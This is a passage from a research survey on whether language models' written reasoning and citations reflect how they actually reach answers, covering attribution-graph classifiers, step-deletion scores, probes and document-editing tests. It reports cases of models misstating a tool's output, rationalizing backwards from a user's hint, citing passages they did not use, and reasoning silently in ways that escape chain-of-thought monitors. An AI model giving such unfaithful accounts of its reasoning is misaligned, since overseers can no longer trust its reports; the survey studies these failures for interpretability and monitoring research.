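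This is a more demanding test of the method than the cosine problems, because the graph was evidence against the researchers' first suspicion. It also shows where attention went, which mattered because both numbers were available and the model had to use one of them. However, Anthropic describes no experiment that suppressed either path, so the explanation has less support than the one for the hint.

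The origin of the number also doesn't settle whether the model was being deceptive. After the model wrote 491, features related to deception and mistakes became active. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation in the user's role, it wrote replies asking whether the assistant was sure. Anthropic concludes that the earlier calculation produced the number, but the model then registered the mismatch and represented its own report as misleading.

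The number 491 is correct and grounded as an answer to the mathematics problem, but false as a report of what the tool returned. The report is also ungrounded, because it would have been the same if the tool had returned 491. A single label for the number would miss this difference, so anyone reading a trace first has to decide which claim the number is supposed to support.

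## Can the reading of these traces be automated?

Software can use attribution graphs to flag some wrong reasoning steps, but nobody has yet shown that it can determine how a model produced a step. After tracing the square root, the guess and the hint by hand, Lindsey and colleagues left open whether faithful and unfaithful reasoning have internal signatures that hold across prompts. If such signatures exist, a classifier could detect them without a person studying each graph. Researchers have since trained several such classifiers, mostly on labels for whether a step or an answer was correct. The patterns these classifiers learned often failed on other tasks.

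### From a graph to a classifier

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, introduced *Circuit-based Reasoning Verification* (CRV), which they developed at Meta and tested on Llama 3.1 8B. It has four stages:

1. Train a transcoder for each of the model's 32 layers and put it in place of that layer's MLP. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active ones at any token.
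2. Build one attribution graph for each reasoning step, at the step's last token.
3. Prune the graph and reduce it to a fixed list of statistics.
4. Give these statistics to a gradient-boosting classifier, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The classifier estimates whether the step is wrong.

The statistics fall into three groups. Global ones include the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are and in which layers they lie. The third group describes the graph's shape, such as the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output, or the density:

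density = links / (nodes × (nodes − 1))

A graph with 50 nodes and 245 links has a density of 245 / (50 × 49) = 0.1. Zhao and colleagues expected faulty steps to have sparse, broken-up graphs, because information would have failed to flow between parts of the computation.

The classifier uses only a graph's statistics, not the meanings of its features. It therefore can't distinguish two graphs with the same statistics, even if one shows the model adding attendance figures and the other shows it retrieving a surname.

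### How well it finds wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues needed a label for every step. They generated arithmetic and Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not"), had Llama solve them in writing, and kept only the labels on which a program and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed. For the GSM8K word problems, they used the larger model's labels alone. They discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because a later step can be valid arithmetic on a wrong number.

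| Task | Steps that are wrong | AUROC of CRV | AUROC of best baseline | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% |
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% |
| Word problems | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% |

The last column shows what an AUROC of 0.702 means in practice. Of 1,000 steps from word problems, about 66 are wrong and 934 are correct. A cut-off that catches 63 of the wrong steps also flags about 744 of the correct ones. Catching almost every error would therefore still mean reading four-fifths of the steps, and only about 8% of the flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 6.6% of steps picked at random. On arithmetic, the same procedure would find about 11 errors among roughly 380 flagged steps, which leaves considerably less to read but still produces many false alarms.

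The Boolean score is also less certain than the size of the dataset suggests, because errors were so rare that the test portion probably contained only about 50.

CRV beat every baseline, but some of the baselines were weak. The strongest on arithmetic and word problems was *energy*, a single number calculated from the model's raw output scores. Linear probes on hidden states scored only 0.54 on arithmetic and 0.56 on word problems, far below the probes of Obeso and colleagues on whole mathematical solutions. For word problems, the best layer to probe was layer 0, where the hidden state represents only the token itself, before any attention or MLP has acted on it. These probes evidently learned little about the computation, so a better-trained probe might come closer to CRV's performance with a tiny fraction of the compute.

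Another result raises doubts about what CRV detects. A graph at a step's last token explains what the model writes next, and only indirectly the number it has just written. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tried building the graph one step earlier, before the model had written any of the step being checked. The AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.860 on arithmetic but stayed at 0.70 on word problems. On word problems, then, the classifier may mostly be detecting that the model has reached a difficult point, which is useful to know but isn't a trace of a calculation going wrong.

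The shape of the graph mattered less than the paper's term "structural fingerprint" implies. When Zhao and colleagues left out one group of statistics at a time on arithmetic, the AUROC fell to 0.883 without the node statistics, 0.896 without the global statistics and 0.909 without the shape statistics. The shape of the written reasoning seems even less informative. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) maps how written steps depend on one another, and finds that this structure helps identify redundant steps but is almost no help in identifying hallucinated ones.

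### Failure on unfamiliar tasks

If wrong steps shared a general signature, a classifier trained on one task would work on the others. Zhao and colleagues tested this directly. Each row below is a classifier, and each column is the task on which they tested it:

| Trained on | Arithmetic | Boolean logic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| Boolean logic | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
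| Word problems | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |

A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on word problems, below the 0.626 that energy scored without any training. This is surprising, because word problems contain a lot of arithmetic. Two other combinations of training and test tasks did worse than guessing, which means that a statistic associated with errors in one task can be associated with correct steps in another.

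Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance. So a single classifier can learn several signatures, but only if it is trained on labelled errors of each kind. The answer to Lindsey and colleagues' question is therefore mostly no so far, at least for statistical signatures like these. Someone checking an ordinary answer, which may mix sums, dates and citations, would need training examples for each.

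He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, found the same limit in code. They built a graph for every line of code that Gemma 2 2B wrote and used GPT-4o to label the wrong lines. On Python, their classifier's AUROC was 0.80 after training on Python, but only 0.55 after training on Java and 0.53 after training on C++. A detector at 0.55 is close to useless, though they call this generalization robust because it beats a baseline of 0.51. Signatures may not carry over between models either. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), which studies graphs of attention instead of features, finds across three model families that the patterns marking hallucination vary with the architecture.

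### Correcting a step by suppressing a feature

Zhao and colleagues also used the classifier to find the causes of errors. Given the expression (7\*((5+9)+7)), Llama correctly worked out that 5 + 9 = 14. It should then have added 7, but it multiplied instead, wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the statistic that contributed most to this decision was an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced it to one feature in the last layer strongly associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

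In a second example, the model had to evaluate (-(5+(4\*9))). It correctly computed 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and got −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made the model write −1 × 41 = −41.

These experiments show that the features influenced what the model did next. They are weaker evidence for the classifier, because suppressing a multiplication feature should discourage multiplication whether or not multiplying is a mistake. Zhao and colleagues call the study exploratory and don't report how often such corrections succeed. A person had to interpret the feature and decide whether to turn it down or up, so this part is not automatic.

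### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The model can still answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the right passage. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to investigate why.

The researchers used three sets of questions that require combining several passages: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Llama 3 8B answered with written reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers. For each set, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers. They merged all the features at each token, so the graphs show how tokens influence one another.

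The graphs of correct answers were deeper and less fragmented than those of incorrect answers, with longer paths, more links, and influence spread over more tokens instead of dominated by a few. On MuSiQue, correct answers also drew more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, and incorrect ones more on the early layers. Qwen3 8B showed similar structural differences. A smaller study of questions about images, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), reports average differences between the graphs of 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers.

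Guo and colleagues interpret the deeper graphs as a sign of fuller reasoning. But they matched the correct and incorrect answers only in number, so the incorrect ones may come from harder questions or have written reasoning of a different length. Either difference could change the shape of a graph without causing the error.

They then trained a neural network to detect these differences, taking the whole graph and its summary statistics as input. They used half of the 1,000 graphs in each set for training and validation and the other half for testing. Averaged over the three sets, the detector was 11.5% more accurate than asking Llama whether its own answer was right and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They compared the detector only with this method, so the result doesn't show whether graphs do better than a probe, which would need much less computation.

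They got more direct evidence by changing the model's attention on 667 MuSiQue questions whose retrieved text mixed useful and irrelevant passages. In the early layers, they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the text the model was writing. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. For example, when asked which character a singer plays in the film *Country Strong*, the unmodified model stopped at the singer's name, Tim McGraw, while the modified one continued to the character, James Canter. Attention to the question therefore seems to affect whether the model finishes its reasoning, though the researchers didn't compare their adjustment with others of similar size.

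### Correctness as a stand-in for provenance

Both CRV and the detector for retrieved documents are trained on correctness labels, so they share the weakness of probes trained on fact-checked labels. The "98" in the arithmetic example is grounded in a multiplication of 7 and 14, but the step is wrong because that multiplication was out of place. A classifier trained on such labels learns to reject the "98" and to accept the cosine of 0.8 that Claude 3.5 Haiku got from the user's hint.

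Guo and colleagues use "faithful" and "correct" interchangeably when they describe their detector, which hides the same problem. A model that ignores the documents and answers correctly from memory counts as faithful. Their analysis of the mixed passages suggests that an answer can have one property without the other. In incorrect answers, more influence ran from the question to words that match the retrieved text, and the researchers conclude that the model relied too heavily on passages that only looked relevant. Such an answer may come straight from the wrong document.

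The labels add some noise. Four of CRV's researchers checked about 700 arithmetic and Boolean steps by hand and agreed with the larger model on 84% of them and with each other on 87%. Even people, then, find some steps hard to grade. Most of the disagreements were about steps after a first error, so the final data exclude those steps.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the right target. Its labels record whether a person judged the written reasoning to be unfaithful, for instance because it seemed to justify an answer the model had already reached. Its method, CIE-Scorer, summarizes each sentence numerically in two ways, once from an attribution graph and once from the model's hidden states. It then measures how well the two sequences of summaries match, and treats a poor match as a sign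 of unfaithful reasoning.

CIE-Scorer classified 69% of the solutions correctly on a set of logic questions and 77% to 78% on three other sets. A language model that read only the text classified 53% to 74% correctly. CRV, retrained for this purpose, reached 68% on one set and 63% on another. Transfer was again uneven, working between some subjects but usually failing when either the training or the test set was mathematical.

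This is the best evidence so far that graphs provide information about faithfulness that the text doesn't. But the annotators relied only on visible signs in the written reasoning, so if a fluent explanation misled them, the classifier was trained on their mistake. Better labels would have to come from interventions, such as changing the hint and recording whether the number changes to match.

### Cost, and another kind of reader

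Zhao and colleagues estimate that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computing than methods that read the text or the hidden states, such as probes. They trained their transcoders on four passes over 10 billion tokens of text, using 32 Nvidia H200 processors. This training is needed only once per model, but every reasoning step then needs its own graph, with up to 4,096 features. They present CRV as a research instrument, not a tool for checking answers in real time. CRV also requires access to the model's weights.

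Long solutions are the main difficulty. When Shen and colleagues ran CRV on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, it ran out of memory on two of their four sets. CIE-Scorer traces only a few tokens in each sentence, chosen because the model was uncertain about them and replacing them changes what follows. This roughly halved the peak memory and, on the two sets that CRV could handle, cut the running time by 47% and 68%.

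Another way to automate the work is to have a language model read and label the features, as human researchers do. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a trial with graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting the annotated graphs were, and people examined the top ten and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, probably because the model was preparing to name a river.

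Two finds in 1,000 is a modest yield, but this approach keeps the meanings that CRV discards. Zhao and colleagues list that loss as a limitation, because their classifier can't check whether a feature for addition is responding to the right numbers. A test of provenance for the museum's total of 8,112 would have to confirm that features for both attendance figures feed into an addition, and that the addition leads to the number in the text. None of these studies includes such a test.

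## Which written reasoning steps does the final answer depend on?

In most of the chains of thought that researchers have tested, the final answer depends strongly on a few steps and barely on many others. Researchers measure this by altering or deleting a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Unlike CRV, which learned to predict whether a step is correct, these tests measure whether the step has any effect, and most of them don't need an attribution graph. The results are hard to interpret because a step can have no measured effect for several reasons, and a model may stop relying on a step once someone has altered it.

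### Altering one step at a time

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind CRV) introduced the *True-Thinking Score* (TTS), which measures how much a single step affects the answer. They treat each sentence of the reasoning as a step, and write y\* for the answer the model gives after its complete reasoning. To measure the probability the model assigns to y\* partway through, they cut the reasoning off after a step and add "The final result is".

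They do this four times, with the step intact or altered and with the earlier steps intact or altered. To alter a step, they change its numbers by up to 3 in either direction, or delete the step if it has no numbers. The four probabilities give two differences:

necessity = P(y\* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y\* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(y\* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y\* | earlier steps altered, step altered)

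TTS = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The score ignores the signs because a step that pushes the model away from y\* also affects it.

Suppose that a model adds up the museum's attendance in writing. It copies the figures for May and June, writes "4,318 + 3,794 = 8,112", and then writes "Check: 8,112 − 3,794 = 4,318". The probabilities of 8,112 might be as follows:

| Earlier steps | Step being tested | Testing the addition | Testing the check |
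|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.98 | 0.990 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.70 | 0.104 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 | 0.100 |

The addition has a necessity of 0.08 and a sufficiency of 0.60, so its score is 0.34. The answer depends little on it when the copied figures are right, because the model can add them again. When those figures are wrong, the intact addition is usually enough to produce 8,112. A test that altered only the addition would have missed most of its effect.

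The check has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.004, so its score is 0.002. Even when the addition above it gives a wrong total and the check contains the right one, the check almost never affects the model's final answer.

### How many steps barely matter

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and called steps that scored 0.005 or less "decorative". On MATH, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Nemotron3-Super-120B had the highest average score, but nearly 30% of its steps were decorative. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, so a calculation can contribute as little to the answer as a remark such as "let me think again".

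On problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the reasoning steps of a 7-billion-parameter model had an average score of about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. These influential steps were mixed in with decorative ones in the same solution, which makes them hard to pick out by reading.

Zhao and colleagues may overestimate the share of decorative steps because they measure the probability of a right answer immediately after each step. Early in a long solution, the model may have no chance of answering correctly yet. All four probabilities are then close to zero, and so is the score, even if everything that follows builds on that step. Later steps did score higher on average, as this would predict. They acknowledge that their method can miss some of the ways a step can causally affect the answer.

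They also tested the scores by deleting steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions and having the model answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy on MATH without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but removing the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly. The model could therefore finish without the low-scoring steps, though the remaining steps may already have contained the results of the deleted ones.

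Zhao and colleagues partly address that problem in a further experiment. They trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 shortened solutions, then had it write its own. On MATH, its average reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488 while its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but a drop from 732 to 488 is a reduction of one third.) On GSM8K, its reasoning became a fifth shorter and its accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. The model could therefore reach its answers without much of the text it used to write.

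### Making a model use a step

If a model uses some steps and ignores others, its hidden states may differ between the two kinds of step. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored 0. They then added the resulting direction to the hidden states of other steps' tokens, at one layer of the model.

The first test used altered steps that the model had ignored, still answering correctly. If the added direction made the model use such a step, its answer should go wrong. On problems from the AMC contest, this happened in 55% of cases with a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen 2.5, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 18% and 4%. If the added direction only disturbed the hidden states crudely, the random one would have had much the same effect, so the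 contrast suggests that the added direction carries information about whether the model uses a step.

The opposite test is less convincing. Subtracting the direction from altered steps that had misled the Qwen model restored the correct answer in 56% of cases, but subtracting a random direction also did so in 27%. All these figures come from the layer that worked best.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the direction to decorative checks. In these cases, the model's answer had followed an earlier error instead of the correct check written after it. Adding the direction to the check recovered the right answer in up to 51% of cases. This is good evidence that the model had not been using some of those checks, since the text already contained the information needed for the right answer. The largest model in the steering tests had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models as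 large as Kimi-K2.6.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Another way to find unnecessary steps is to see how early a model settles on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three methods on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. All the questions were multiple choice with four options, and each method had to predict the model's final choice from the beginning of its reasoning:

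- An *attention probe* combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far, giving more weight to the informative ones. Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance.
- *Forced answering* interrupts the reasoning and has the model choose an option immediately.
- A *text monitor*, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial reasoning and reports the option it has settled on. It can also reply "N/A", which discourages it from working out the answer for itself.

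When the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model has settled on an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave the eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through the four options three times.

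Boppana and colleagues measured performativity by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. Suppose the monitor's accuracy rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 over a typical response while the probe's rises from 0.8 to 0.95. Their slopes are 0.60 and 0.15, a difference of 0.45. This difference would be zero if the probe stayed more accurate than the monitor by the same amount throughout.

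| Model and comparison | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The MMLU questions came from a corrected version of the test and mostly require recall. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions that usually take several steps. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe, forced answers and monitor for DeepSeek-R1 all started near chance and improved together, as they should if the model was working out the answer as it wrote. GPT-OSS fits this pattern less well, since its gap on GPQA-Diamond was still about half as large as its gap on MMLU.

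Forced answering is stronger evidence about dependence than the probe, because it is an intervention. If the model gives the same answer after a tenth of its reasoning as it does at the end, it didn't need the rest to reach that answer. The probe only shows that the hidden states contain enough information to predict the answer.

### When a model changes course

Reasoning models often write that they have made a mistake or should reconsider. A reader can learn something from these remarks only if models make them less often when their answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues checked whether this was true in 522 of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from the first step to the last. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others.

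Such remarks are therefore a sign of real uncertainty, but a weak one. The paper's abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, which overstates a difference of about two to one. The timing was also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS, the remarks tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the number of steps the researchers allowed between a shift and a remark.

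Individual cases can be clearer. In one, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code, and the probe at first predicted an answer that would be correct in Python 2. The probe's prediction changed when the written reasoning reached the difference between the two versions. The model may have used its reasoning to correct itself, but the timing alone doesn't show that the written text caused the change.

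### Reasoning that follows an early answer

Researchers have also changed an early answer to see what happens to the reasoning that follows. Google's Gemma 2 9B answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. On three of four tasks, a linear probe could predict the model's answer from its hidden states just before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9. The probe did less well on logical deduction, where a model has more need to work through the steps.

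The researchers then pushed the hidden states towards the opposite answer as the model wrote. A strong enough push often changed the answer. In 34 of 69 responses about sport, the model stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. In another 31, it made up a fact that supported the new answer. For example, it wrote that bicycle kicks, a football move, were common in basketball, and then judged it plausible that a basketball player had scored one.

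The first group suggests that an early answer can bypass the written steps, and the second suggests that it can shape them. However, the push may also have disturbed the model's stored knowledge about sport. If so, the model could have invented the fact about basketball because its recall was faulty, and then based its answer on that fact as usual.

How much a model needs to write also depends on its ability. The UK AI Security Institute tested this in work behind its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the tests found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, without any written working. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and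 colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without a written chain of thought when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture.

### Irrelevant text and rows of dots

Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct reasoning sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning.

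Both results support Kambhampati's account of written reasoning, but both come from models trained on the substitute text. The experiments therefore show that useful reasoning text doesn't have to make sense, but not that an ordinary model's readable steps have no effect on its answer.

Dots can help because a transformer does some computation at every token. Each additional token, whatever it is, adds hidden states that later tokens can use. Changing one dot to a comma might therefore make no difference, even though deleting all the dots could make the problem too hard for the model.

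The same distinction affects the True-Thinking Score. Zhao and colleagues change the numbers in steps that contain them, which tests whether the answer depends on the step's content. They delete steps without numbers, which also removes the computation at those tokens. The scores of a calculation and a purely verbal remark therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

### Why a step may seem to have no effect

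A model can use a step and still give the same answer without it. If two lines both state that the total is 8,112, altering only one may not change the answer because the model can use the other. The two paths to "Austin" caused the same problem inside the model. Altering the earlier steps removes some of this duplication, but the original question stays intact, so the model can still redo a short calculation from the beginning.

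Checks are particularly hard to assess because a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, and so does a check that the model ignores. Zhao and colleagues partly separate these cases by introducing an error earlier in the reasoning and seeing whether the original check corrects it. But the model wrote that check when there was no error to find. To test whether a model can check its work, a researcher should introduce the error first and then let the model write the check.

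In a similar experiment, Kang, Musker and colleagues (*Schrödinger's CoT*, 2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in writing, using 256 solutions with the same layout. For example, to add 435 to 111, the model adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed a digit in one step, for instance turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30". A model that relied on the written numbers should then continue with 641.

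On average, the model followed the altered number in 39.3% of cases. Even when it only had to copy the total from the end of its reasoning, it copied an altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original. When the model doesn't follow an alteration, the usual interpretation is that its original answer didn't depend on the altered step.

Kang and colleagues then let the model continue reasoning after the error, and classified 60 of the results by hand:

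| What the model did next | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that made up for the error | 10.0% |
| Continued with the error but gave the correct answer anyway | 13.3% |

In one case of the third kind, the model had to add 175 to 252, and the researchers had changed the first amount to be added from 100 to 500. The model continued with "252 + 500 - 325" and got the correct total, 427. The 325 is hard to explain unless the model already had the answer in some form.

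The corrections are harder to interpret because they may be real checks, or they could reflect a conflict between the altered number and an answer the model had already reached. Either way, the model usually detected the change, so it may not have used the altered number afterward.

### How the test can change the result

Kang and colleagues tested this possibility on one of the intermediate additions by changing the number inside the model, at one layer at a time, instead of in the text. The model mostly followed the altered number when the change was in layers 5 to 19, but mostly gave the original result when it was in earlier or later layers. The researchers suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency, and that a change in the middle layers comes too late for the model to adjust.

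They then controlled the model's attention directly. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other problems that they had left unaltered, and forced the model to use these patterns while it read the altered step. For comparison, they also used patterns from altered problems, and let the model set its attention freely:

| Attention while reading the altered step | Model followed the altered number |
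|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from altered problems | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from unaltered problems | 73.3% |

The second row shows that fixing the attention doesn't by itself make the model follow the altered number. The result depends on which attention pattern is used. The model usually relies on the number when it processes the step as it would in a normal solution, but usually doesn't when it can react to the alteration. A researcher who only edited the text would conclude that the step matters in about a fifth of cases, although it may matter in most cases when the text is unedited.

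This evidence is narrow. It comes from easy sums, and the effect was weaker for most of the other steps that the researchers tried. Forcing the model to use attention patterns from another problem may also make it rely on a number more than it normally would, so the 73.3% is not a clean measurement of ordinary behaviour.

Still, the result is a reason to doubt whether some of the steps that Zhao and colleagues report as decorative really are, because changing the numbers in a step usually makes it wrong. In one of their examples, a model checks some trigonometry, and the edit changes 1/(cos x sin x) to 4/(cos x sin x). The model's confidence in its answer changed by less than one part in a hundred billion. The model may never have used the check, or it may have recognized an obvious error and ignored it. The steering results favour the first explanation for some steps, but they don't show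 how many.

### Letting the model write the replacement

Another method is to let the model write a different step itself. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues have a model continue many times from the same point in its reasoning. They compare the final answers it reaches after writing the original sentence with those it reaches after writing one with a different meaning. Suppose 90 of 100 continuations reach 8,112 with the original sentence and 88 of 100 with a different one. The original sentence then made little difference, but it would have mattered a great deal if the second figure were 40. The most influential sentences were typically those that set out a plan or backtracked on an earlier step.

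This method, called *resampling*, addresses two of the weaknesses of the True-Thinking Score. It avoids planting an error that the model might detect, and it lets the effects of an early step develop over the rest of the solution. It can still miss a step that the model used, because the model may reach the same answer by another route. Every step also needs many complete continuations, and Boppana and colleagues consider thorough resampling too computationally demanding for very long reasoning or for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

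### Steps that matter but are pattern-matched

A step may be pattern-matched even when the answer clearly depends on it. Suppose the museum's sheet gave no figure for June and the model made up a plausible 3,800, bringing the total to 8,118. Changing the 3,800 would change the total, so the step could still get a high score. The addition would be grounded in the two numbers on the page, but the total would be unreliable as a report of the museum's attendance.

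The order of the text can also mislead. Claude 3.5 Haiku started from an answer hinted at by a user and worked backwards to a cosine of 0.8, the step that appeared to produce that answer. Testing whether the answer depends on the cosine would not reveal this, because it would not show where the cosine came from. To trace a claim through written reasoning, a researcher has to test first whether the answer depends on the step, and then whether the step depends on the document, fact or calculation that it reports.

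Training can strengthen the link between a model's reasoning and its final answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. In models whose reasoning had not been deliberately degraded, this made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. But the reward depends only on how the reasoning relates to the output, so a model could earn it with the invented figure for June as well as with a real one, provided that the total followed from it.

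## Did a cited claim come from the document or from memory?

The most direct test is to change the document, ask the question again and see whether the claim changes too. This shows whether the model follows the document or its memory when the two conflict. In ordinary use, though, they often agree, and then either could have produced the claim. Methods that remove passages instead of changing them are poor at telling the two sources apart. A probe on the model's hidden states does far better when only one source contains the answer, but its labels are hard to check when both do.

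### Correct and faithful citations

Many systems put numbered passages in the prompt and have the model cite one or more of them after each statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties of such a citation. It is *correct* if the passage supports the statement. It is *faithful* if the passage also was in the prompt and had a causal effect on the statement. A citation can therefore be correct without being faithful.

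Their example is a question about the capital of Germany. Passage 1 says that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and passage 2 says that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation:

| Citation | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | took the answer from passage 1 | correct and faithful |
| Passage 1 | recalled "Berlin", then found a passage that agreed | correct but unfaithful |
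| Passage 2 | recalled "Berlin", then found a passage that mentioned it | incorrect and unfaithful |

A *post-rationalized citation* supports a claim that the model produced without using the cited document, as when it recalls "Berlin" and then cites passage 1. (Wallat and colleagues also use the term for the nightlife citation.) A fact-checker that can reject the nightlife citation still can't detect this one, because the text is the same as if the model had read the answer in passage 1. Guo and colleagues' graph-based detector can't detect it either, because they trained the detector on correctness labels.

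Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards, so their citations are always unfaithful. These citations still help a reader check a claim, but they don't show where the claim came from.

### Changing a number in the document

Abbas and colleagues apply their editing test to numbers, usually years, that appear in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace the number in the passages with a false one. If the model then gives the false number, it is using the document, and if it repeats the original, it is answering from memory.

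For a question about when the Seljuk Empire began and ended, the researchers edited the passages to give the year 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote, correctly, that the empire began in 1037. It took that year from memory, but cited two passages that no longer contained it. When the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model followed the document and wrote, falsely, that the phone came out on June 29, 1967.

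On ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest one tested (14 billion). For Llama 3.1 8B it was 15.7%.

The researchers exclude from these rates any number that also appears in the question, because the model could have copied it from there. They also discard answers that contain neither the old number nor the new one, which made up 19% to 24% of the records. Their stated rule discards answers that contain both numbers too, but in the published rates, such an answer counts as coming from the document if it gives the new number, mentions the old one and includes an objection that the source looks wrong.

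The exception matters for the 14-billion-parameter model, which did this 140 times. Without those answers, its rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

The test can also overcount answers from memory if the original answer remains elsewhere in the prompt. Abbas and colleagues at first edited each passage's text but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then have 2029 in its text, and a model that took 2016 from the title would seem to be answering from memory. When they also edited the titles and excluded numbers that appear in the question, the measured rate of answers from memory for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

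Knowing that a claim has a citation barely helps you tell whether the model took it from the document or from memory. Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage for all 35 of the claims it took from memory and for 96% of those it took from the document. Four programs that judge whether a passage supports a claim were only slightly better than chance at separating the two groups, with an average AUROC of 0.53.

Abbas and colleagues attribute this failure to a model answering from memory and then picking a citation that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary answers well, but it doesn't fit their own test, where the edited passages no longer contain the number the model recalled. A good checker should have detected that the year in the claim differed from the year in the passage, so at least part of the failure is a weakness of the checkers.

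### Does an edited document still test the original answer?

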